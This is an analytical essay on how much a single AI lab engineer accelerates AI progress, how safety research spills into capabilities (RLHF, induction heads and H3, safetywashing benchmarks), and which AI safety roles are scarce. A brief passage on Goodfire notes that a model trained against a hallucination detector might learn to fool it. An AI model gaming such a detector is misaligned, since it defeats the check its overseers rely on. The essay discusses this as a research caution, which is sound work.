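| Share of a job added is 0.5 | 0.010% | 53 minutes |
| *α* = 0.26 | 0.013% | 68 minutes |
| *N* = 500 | 0.080% | 7 hours |
| The engineer does the work of five average ones | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |

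An engineer's effect depends heavily on the lab's size, which changes while they work there. If a lab with 2,000 technical staff tripled every year, one engineer would add about 64 minutes in the first year and 21 in the second, and the total would never exceed 1.6 hours however long they stayed. No lab can keep tripling for long, but an engineer who joined in 2024 had a considerably larger proportional effect than one who joins now.

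### Can compute stand in for people?

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between people and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1. At 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so an extra engineer without extra chips adds nothing. Above 1, a lab that is short of chips can largely make up for it with more or better people, who might design experiments that need less computing.

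Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depended on the model they fitted. In the baseline version, people and compute substituted for each other easily. They then accounted for the growing size of the best models, reasoning that some ideas must be tested near full scale, which takes far more compute. In that version the two were strong complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Four companies make a small sample, and DeepSeek was founded only in 2023. The estimates leave open whether an additional engineer at a lab short of chips adds more than in the starting case or almost nothing.

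Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and he thinks public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This seems to favour people over chips, because people find the algorithms, yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, since a lab may then need a great deal of compute to discover how to train a model with less. On that reading, an engineer who gets more experiments out of the same chips, as OpenAI's infrastructure engineers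 try to do, eases the compute shortage for everyone else, and so speeds up the lab much more than one who only joins the queue to run experiments.

### An average contributor or an exceptional one

80,000 Hours once asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Its *Anonymous advice* contains the eleven answers it received. One expert argued that an individual hardly affects the pace of the field, because companies already have billions of dollars in incentives to advance it. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person is an increase of 1 in 6,000. Another expert, who also thought speeding up capabilities was bad, agreed that a single engineer or researcher usually makes little difference.

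A third expert, writing separately, described a small field in which talent is extremely concentrated and top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". This expert thought that very talented people who choose safety over capabilities help in two ways, by slowing capabilities work and speeding up safety work.

Both views can be right, but about different people. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 6,000 authors produce half of all progress and the other 5,940 produce the rest. Each of the 60 then accounts for an average of 1 part in 120, 50 times the simple average of 1 in 6,000. Each of the others accounts for about 1 part in 12,000, half the simple average. The 1-in-6,000 figure would therefore be too high for a typical contributor and far too low for an exceptional one.

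The figure has problems even as an average. Many conference authors never work on frontier models, so the number of people who push the frontier forward may be much smaller than 6,000. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that one more person adds a full share of the work, whereas with *α* at 0.4 they would add only two fifths of a share. The claim about top talent also has a gap, because a large contribution to progress can have a small counterfactual effect. A researcher who makes an important discovery gets credit for all of it, but if three other teams were a month away from the same idea, the discovery brought AI forward by at most a month.

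An engineer's effect depends on the kind of work as well as on talent. 80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that scaling up models did most to speed up AI, and that fine-tuning and building applications did less. Another of the anonymous experts singled out work that makes training large models more efficient, but noted that some of it suits only today's hardware or closely resembles what others are doing. The infrastructure engineer in OpenAI's advertisement does work close to the kind that raises the most concern. But if the job is mostly finding broken machines in one cluster, much of that work loses its value when the company replaces the cluster.

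The expert who used the conference figure excluded large labs and funders from the argument, and the same exclusion applies to anyone who influences many careers. If advice led 200 of a lab's 2,000 engineers to leave, and the lab could replace none of them, the model implies that the lab would move about 4% slower and lose 15 days a year. The small estimate for one engineer should therefore be used by an engineer choosing alone, but not by an organisation that advises hundreds.

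### What coding agents change

The agents that have taken over much of a lab engineer's hands-on work are improving quickly. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates may not hold for all of an engineer's work.

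An engineer hired mainly to watch training runs is therefore easier to do without than one hired to write serving code. This means the share of a job that a candidate adds can overstate the work they add. If a lab leaves a post empty when its chosen candidate declines, the share is 1, but the lab may still get much of the work done by running more agents.

For the rest of the week, the effect depends on how people and agents work together. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If those agents worked as well as people and needed no supervision, a lab with 2,000 technical staff would have the equivalent of 14,000. One more engineer would then speed the lab up by about 15 minutes a year instead of 1.75 hours.

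However, agents still need a good deal of supervision. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck on what agents produce, and *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person to respond. A new engineer adds attention, which allows the lab to direct more agents. If agents multiply everyone's output by the same factor, the new engineer is still one person among 2,000, and the original estimate of 0.02% still holds.

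That factor may be large. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean programming forum post summarizing the study, reports that engineers at Anthropic were each submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' output of new code rose considerably, and engineers were no more likely to delete or undo agents' code than code written by people. But engineers chose when to adopt the agents, so the adopters may have differed in other ways. Five times as many code changes also may not mean five times as much useful work.

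Suppose it did mean that, and the lab's supply of chips stayed the same. Labour would suddenly be plentiful compared with compute, and the elasticity of substitution would start to matter a great deal:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effect on *α*, starting from 0.4 | Time gained per year from one more engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (people need chips) | Falls to 0.12 | About 30 minutes |
| 1 (the simple formula) | Stays at 0.4 | 1.75 hours |
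| 2 (people can replace chips) | Rises to 0.6 | 2.6 hours |

If people and chips are complements, agents make an additional engineer less valuable, because the lab then has more labor than its chips can support. Agents also use chips. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than the top salary advertised for the company's infrastructure job.

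Agents also change which engineers are hard to replace. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. Anthropic (2026) is offering professors, founders and senior engineers the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for a temporary research residency, even if they have never worked in machine learning. It argues that framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve. An engineer who mostly carries out other people's instructions competes directly with agents, while one who is good at deciding what twenty agents should do next could be worth several average colleagues.

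### From one lab to the frontier

Speeding up one lab by an hour does not bring highly capable AI an hour closer if another lab would have built it first. A delay at Anthropic gives some idea of the difference. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

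Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Taking that share of the 1.75 hours in the starting case leaves 5 to 8 minutes for each year the engineer works at the lab.

The comparison is loose, partly because Anthropic delayed only one large training run for six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued, and the lab could use the time to prepare a better run. The 1.75 hours are a gain in the lab's overall progress. An hour of overall progress should count for more than an hour's delay to a single run, so 5 to 8 minutes may be too low.

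The percentage also depends on the lab's position in the race. If Anthropic is well ahead when dangerous capabilities arrive, slowing it down delays those capabilities by nearly as much as it delays Anthropic, but if it is well behind, slowing it down may make no difference. The forecasters' median covers many such possibilities for one company at one moment, and an engineer joining a lab that trails the leaders should expect a smaller effect than one joining the leader.

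An engineer's work can also spread beyond the lab in ways that a delay does not. A faster training method may reach rival labs through a published paper or a colleague who changes jobs, and an impressive model may persuade investors to put more money into the whole industry. One of the anonymous experts worried most about openness of this kind and advised people to work only for companies that keep their research closed. An improvement that rivals copied immediately would speed up every lab and could advance the frontier by the full 1.75 hours or more, but it would hardly advance the frontier if it stayed inside a lab that was never going to be first.

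## How safety work and engineering skill feed into capabilities

An engineer who turns down the infrastructure job and joins a safety team may still speed up AI development. Capabilities spillover occurs when safety work, or the skills learned for it, makes AI more capable or more widely used. This can happen when people change teams, a safety technique improves a product, other researchers build on a published finding, teams share tools, or safer products bring in more money for training. The more spillover a safety job produces, the less acceleration the engineer avoids by taking it.

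### People who change teams

Building training pipelines, cleaning data and writing tests take much the same skills on a safety team as on a product team. Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that some members of the safety team he led at OpenAI began applying the team's results to the company's products, and that this effort became a separate team.

Companies may also redirect people before they start. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting during the hiring process that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other jobs. It names no companies and gives no figures, so this could be rare.

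The expected effect of one safety engineer moving to capabilities work is small. If a quarter of safety engineers made that move for two years, the average would be half a year each, or about 53 minutes of acceleration at the illustrative rate of 1.75 hours a year for one engineer at a large lab. An engineer can also refuse a transfer, but nobody can stop others from using a published result. A programme that trains hundreds of people for safety jobs has less control over where they end up.

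### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A newly pre-trained language model can continue a text but often fails to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of the model's answers and choose the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

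Christiano worked on this for safety reasons. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with AI help, and train the model on their judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this, so they had little interest in the deeper problems, such as how to stop a model from doing things that only look good to the person judging. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would move on to those problems. Some more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, build on that basic version.

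OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours thinks the technique has arguably sped up the whole field. One critic, commenting on Christiano's post, estimated that ChatGPT advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which they considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. They also didn't think other companies were about to do the same, because only Anthropic had built a similar system and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

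Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to users and making it easy to try, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without him. He expects safety research in general to account for a small part of progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed progress up.

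Christiano and the critic were closer on the overall numbers than they first seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at roughly $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano readily accepted this estimate. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building general AI.

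They still disagreed about how much of this was due to RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model, so comparing the two gives some evidence. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT far better. But OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, including their training data. The critic later argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was commercially unviable and showed what companies get without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

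Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano replied that timing matters a lot. He is right, but it matters for the harm as well. If his work brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers could start on the harder problems a year earlier, but AI companies also had better products that much sooner.

### Published findings

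Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its answers. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. That December, the designers of the Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) architecture credited this work as an inspiration, according to the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*.

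H3 is an alternative to attention that needs only slightly more than twice as much computing when a text doubles in length, while attention needs about four times as much. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of such designs, previous alternatives had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. H3's designers used the Anthropic paper to sketch how a small attention model solves the recall problem, then built layers that could solve it without attention.

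Within a year, newer designs had replaced H3's fixed mechanism with one that adapts to the input. *Mamba* (2023), the best known of them, uses a simplified version of H3's structure. The case study's author doubted that H3 itself would bring powerful AI much closer. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, said that other papers had also credited interpretability with capabilities advances, but he knew of no such advance that had lasted as models grew. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) counts H3 among many cases in which interpretability improved models. He is optimistic that interpretability will eventually make AI safer, but cannot yet point to a success story.

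Interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far may not be reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, suggest that the effect may be small because interpretability is not yet good enough to contribute much to anything. Better tools would help both safety and capabilities. One commenter on the H3 case expected capabilities to gain more, because more people work on them and progress is easier. Another replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could be hugely valuable. That is a good reason not to judge a finding only by how many people use it for each purpose.

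Some companies now use interpretability to improve models on purpose. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Our Series B* (2026) that it halved a language model's hallucinations this way. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with two Goodfire staff members, the company trained a hallucination detector and used it as a source of reward. The staff members acknowledged that such methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet, since a model might learn to fool the detector.

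Safety researchers disagree about how much to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that publishing lets others check and extend the work, and helps newcomers find jobs. But a researcher cannot take a finding back once it is published. A few findings also matter far more than the rest, so five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth, more fundamental one will be harmless. They recommend showing the riskiest work only to a small trusted group at first and publishing low-risk work widely. Of the researchers they asked, Stephen Casper thought that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, while Neel Nanda worried more that secrecy would paralyse a young field. Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, has written that the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish and weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk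 of acceleration.

The effect of secrecy also depends on who keeps the secret. If a nonprofit withholds a finding, no lab can use it, including those that might have used it to make their models safer. A frontier lab that withholds a finding keeps it from rivals, but its own pre-training team can still use it. One of the anonymous experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted thought capabilities research could be acceptable in a private team that would hold back unsafe systems, but expected that most teams promising to become private when it matters would publish too much before then.

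### Shared tools inside a lab

OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, completed in 2019, required a lot of new infrastructure for training and running the models. The company was developing GPT-2 at the same time. Christiano does not say how much other teams used the infrastructure, so this shows only that safety projects can produce tools with other uses. But he counts his early work on training language models among the ways he sped up AI.

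Interpretability tools could have a similar effect. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a tool that reliably shows whether a network has learned a particular concept. A safety researcher could use it to look for deception, and a product engineer could use it to find out sooner whether a round of fine-tuning worked.

Agents that carry out research are the most general tool of this kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that they could speed up both safety and capabilities research, but that safety research may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An engineer who builds an agent to run safety experiments may therefore help capabilities teams more than safety teams, if both can use it.

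### Trust and revenue

Companies can sell a model more easily if it does what customers want and does not embarrass them. 80,000 Hours points out that better products attract investment, which can pay for faster progress on the underlying models. ChatGPT, for example, had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Christiano's critic thought RLHF made this possible by keeping the model from saying controversial things, which the critic considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem with those chatbots was that their underlying models were much weaker.

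The effect of building misuse detectors depends on what the lab would do without them. If it would release the model anyway, the detectors reduce misuse and probably add little revenue. If it would hold the model back, the detectors allow it to start selling the model, which exposes the public to some added risk. One of the anonymous experts similarly said that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it leads a company to deploy something otherwise too risky.

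Christiano thinks it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them. He also expects that holding back useful products now would make progress faster and more abrupt later, as people discovered what the models could do. Even if he is right, revenue from safer products still speeds up AI in the meantime, and the comparison should include that downside.

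### Measuring spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called these side effects "capabilities externalities" and suggested that safety researchers try to avoid them. They proposed measuring how much a new method improves a safety metric and how much it improves ordinary performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method that improves only the safety metric clearly helps safety, but one that improves both may do no more for safety than general progress would have. One of their examples is anomaly detection, in which a model flags unusual inputs. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but researchers can also improve it without making the models much more accurate.

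Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. But one of the anonymous experts thought a complete solution would have to include work in some areas closely tied to capabilities. If so, people who avoid all work with capabilities externalities will leave part of the problem unsolved.

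Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capabilities. Their main analysis had three steps:

- They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
- They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that best separates the models. It captured 70.8% of the variation between them, and its value for each model is that model's capabilities score.
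- For each safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their safety scores. At 100%, both scores put the models in the same order, and at −100% in opposite orders.

In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
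| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
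| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they counted correlations below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capabilities. A lab could raise its scores on those simply by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

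The results sometimes depended heavily on the choice of metric. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also depends on how often the model is right. Another metric, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%.

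These correlations show whether more capable models do better on safety tests, but not whether safety work makes models more capable. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make models avoid common misconceptions without making them better at anything else. TruthfulQA scores would still correlate strongly with capabilities across existing models, even though the project had no direct spillover. Measuring direct spillover requires Hendrycks and Mazeika's second measurement, which compares the same model with and without the method. Even that would miss indirect effects, such as induction heads inspiring H3 and ChatGPT attracting investment.

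Later work also showed that such correlations can be unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The share of harmless records correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across twenty. A measure that also counted unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. On R-Judge's headline metric, always answering "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

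*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capabilities benchmarks tend to rank models consistently, but benchmarks for the same safety property often do not. This may be because a property such as bias has many aspects. Given this inconsistency, a low correlation between one safety benchmark and capabilities is weak evidence that another safety benchmark will also have a low correlation.

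However, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects with a low measured correlation with capabilities. This rule might exclude work that merely makes models better at answering questions, but the induction heads research could easily have qualified for funding.

### Comparing an engineer with a researcher

The argument for research over engineering usually assumes that research contributes less to capabilities, but this depends on the project. For example, an engineer who builds tests of whether models resist jailbreaks probably speeds up AI less than a safety researcher who looks for better ways to train models on human judgements. The tests reveal a weakness that does not seem to go away as models become more capable, and they offer little help in training the next model, while the researcher may produce a method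 that every lab wants. Ren and colleagues argue that much research on scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, amounts to making models better at answering questions.

Building a test for safety research can also help capabilities work. GPQA was meant to provide questions hard enough for realistic experiments on scalable oversight, but Wang and colleagues used it as one of their two measures of capability, and a lab can likewise use it to track its progress. Labs could also train their models on a published safety test, and the test would then no longer show how the models behave in situations it does not cover.

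Christiano's estimate of his own effect is another reason not to rely on job titles. He made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI a few days closer, and that he was among the 100 people who sped up AI the most but not among the top ten. If "a few days" means three, he sped up AI by 18 hours a year, about ten times as much as the illustrative engineer speeds up a single lab. This is a poor estimate for someone starting a safety job now, because the field was much smaller then and few researchers are as influential. But it shows that a safety researcher can speed up AI far more than an ordinary lab engineer.

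Most safety researchers probably still speed up AI less than they would as lab engineers, because that isn't their goal. A reasonable guess is a tenth to a third as much. Someone who tests jailbreak defences could have almost no effect, while someone who invents a widely used training method could speed up AI more than they would as an engineer.

How much a piece of safety work speeds up capabilities can depend on whether it is published. Suppose a safety researcher at a nonprofit discovers a way to train models with 5% less compute. If they tell nobody, the discovery has no effect on capabilities. If they tell one lab, that lab can run more experiments on the same chips, and if they publish it, every lab can. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique could help malicious users. A similar assessment of whether it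 could speed up capabilities would make researchers consider this before they publish, though they would often have to guess.

### Is the line too blurred to use?

One of the anonymous experts thought the distinction between safety and capabilities was often too fuzzy to guide action. Work on interpretability, robustness and the alignment of current models can plausibly advance both. The boundaries of the safety field also keep moving, and it now includes work that many people once considered irrelevant to the most extreme risks. Ren and colleagues add that people often count research as safety work because of who did it, and that companies and grant applicants have reasons to call their work safety research.

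However, Ren and colleagues think researchers should measure the overlap with capabilities instead of arguing about it. They set out plausible arguments for and against working on many research areas, and found that these arguments predicted the correlations poorly. For instance, an older robustness test that uses deliberately misleading sentences had a correlation of 81.5% with capabilities, while jailbreak tests, which sound similar, had negative correlations. The results from Wang and colleagues weaken the case for measurement, because a correlation that falls from 0.85 to 0.16 as more models are added to the sample is also a poor guide.

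A better reply is that people can compare two projects without knowing exactly where the line is. Another of the anonymous experts thought you can tell little about whether a project is good or bad from the label "capabilities", but would still ask whether it makes training large models more efficient, whether it will encourage others to spend more on them, and who will see the results. The answers are clearly different for a job speeding up pre-training and a job testing jailbreak defences, though a job improving RLHF may fall somewhere in between. The engineer with two offers can ask each team what its last few projects were, which other teams used the results, and what it published.

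## Which safety roles are hard to fill

The case for turning down a lab engineering job rests partly on a shortage of safety researchers. AI safety employers have reported shortages for years, but not always of researchers.

### From engineers to experimenters

In 2021, Andy Jones of Anthropic said the company would always like more researchers, but a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told him the same. He traced the shortage to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Researchers could now test their worries about AI on a real system instead of only making predictions, but the experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to build such software. Jones encouraged people to apply if they could write a substantial addition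 to a major machine-learning library.

Jones was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the argument for research depends on the opposite of what he described. Many people were also trying to enter the field. Around the same time, Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, received 500 applications for a machine-learning boot camp with 30 places.

By 2024, labs' safety teams mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly. MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, interviewed 31 people that winter and spring, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between half an hour and two hours. MATS used them to sort researchers into three types, which its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling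 the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast episode from January 2026:

- **Connectors** turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of experimental research. Paul Christiano is one of Kidd's examples.
- **Iterators** push an existing line of research forward by running many experiments and learning from each. Neel Nanda is an example.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research themselves, but contribute most by managing people and projects.

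Most Iterators are research contributors, although experienced ones often lead projects. Connectors usually run their own organisations or teams. The 2024 interviews showed that demand for the three types depended on the employer:

| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
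| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. They also required very strong software skills, because a weak programmer can get lost in a frontier lab's code. Small organisations had little use for Connectors, since most had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test those ideas.

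Iterators were in high demand, but they may not have been the hardest to find. Many employers wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Such an employer might still find it harder to hire the managers. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called management its most important vacancy. It had struggled to find anyone who had managed people in a research or engineering setting and was also enthusiastic about the team's research.

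### The shortage of senior people

Job advertisements gave only a partial view of which roles were hard to fill. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reported that the 80,000 Hours job board had relatively few openings for beginners or senior people. But employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with many years of experience, and 80,000 Hours suspected that they filled many of those jobs without advertising.

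Later that year, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations which candidates were hardest to find. They named potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (*Survey results*, 2025). Technical researchers were not on the list, which is some evidence against a general shortage of researchers. But the survey also covered policy organisations, and the published summary omits how many leaders gave each answer. Several leaders thought a short course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI for most jobs, but not for technical research. This suggests that technical research takes longer to get into, even if applicants are plentiful.

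MATS Research repeated its interviews in the last quarter of 2025, this time with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the main shortage in technical work was of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring suffers, so organisations looked for people who needed little supervision and could contribute right away. When assessing candidates, they most trusted recommendations from respected colleagues who had worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would take up time they could not spare.

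Kidd said that managers were stretched, with some people at OpenAI managing 10 to 20 others. He believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Employers told him they had the money and a clear need to hire, but candidates did not meet their standards. They considered whether each new hire would be good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others.

A few larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but their own headcount rules stopped them. One more good applicant adds almost nothing to the number of people such an organisation employs, however scarce good applicants are.

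### Putting safety measures into production

Rohin Shah's safety team at Google DeepMind already had plenty of ideas and needed people to implement them. In an interview with Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025, Shah said that over the past year or two the team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who would rather work out the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This meant putting more weight on software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

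The difficulty is that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet many requirements at once, including following instructions, speaking many languages, responding quickly and behaving safely. Shah guessed that there were around a hundred. Changing the model's training to make it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they cannot solve every problem. An engineer who wants to add a safety measure therefore has to show that it does no damage elsewhere. Research taste still helps, because somebody has to design a fair test of whether the measure works.

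Shah does the hiring himself, so this is first-hand evidence, though only about one team. The labs in the MATS interviews made the same distinction between research and implementation. MATS Research adds that implementation roles need senior software skills, which usually take years in industry to build, and that nobody can really study the work outside a frontier lab. Labs therefore fill these roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

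A lab can therefore badly need implementers and still hire few from outside. This also affects how much difference an outside hire makes. If the lab would otherwise have moved one of its product engineers to the safety team, hiring an outsider keeps that engineer on the product team. The safety team gets someone who knows the systems less well, and the lab has one more person doing capabilities work, at least until the point when it would have replaced the engineer. But if no suitable engineer at the lab wants to move, the outsider may add nearly one full-time person's work to the safety team. An applicant can find out which is more likely by asking whether the team has already tried to recruit inside the company.

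Internal hiring also gives an engineer a reason to take the infrastructure job. After two years on a lab's training systems, they might be a stronger candidate for an implementation role on its safety team than someone who spent that time on safety fellowships. They would have to want to move by then, and the safety team would need a vacancy.

### Thousands of fellows

Fellowships are the usual way into safety research. A fellow typically spends a few months on a research project with a mentor. In late April 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed roughly three years of posts and documents on hiring by people in the field. Many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, yet together they expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field, give the same total for around 20 fellowships.

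Individual programmes report similar acceptance rates. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and puts the range for similar programmes at 1% to 5%. Kidd thought Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 2%. Anthropic says that fellowship has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. Kidd also reported, in the comments on his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025.

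Programmes turn away many people while employers cannot fill senior posts, because a newcomer cannot do a senior researcher's job and cannot do a junior one without a supervisor. Suppose a field has 25 research leads who can each supervise four contributors, making 100 contributor posts. If 300 people are good enough to fill them, 200 miss out. Another qualified applicant would only raise that number to 201, but another lead would make room for four more contributors.

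Managers may make room for even more hires. One of the people who wrote up the 2024 MATS interviews estimated that a manager allows an organisation to hire 5 to 10 more Iterators. If the organisation could not have hired them otherwise, and the manager is credited with half of what they produce, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees.

Zurek found that many fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, so mentors' time cannot be the only limit. Some applicants may not have been good enough. Others probably were but got overlooked, because a programme with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Someone who narrowly gets a place may therefore be no better than many who are rejected.

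Acceptance rates also make the field look more competitive than it is, because people apply to several programmes. An applicant with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of getting at least one offer if the decisions were independent. In practice, programmes look for similar things, so a strong candidate has much better odds than this and a weak one much worse. Some people also take more than one fellowship, so the 2,000 to 2,500 places for 2026 will go to a somewhat smaller number of people. Chris Clay collected profiles of over 600 alumni of nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 11% had gone on to do another fellowship.

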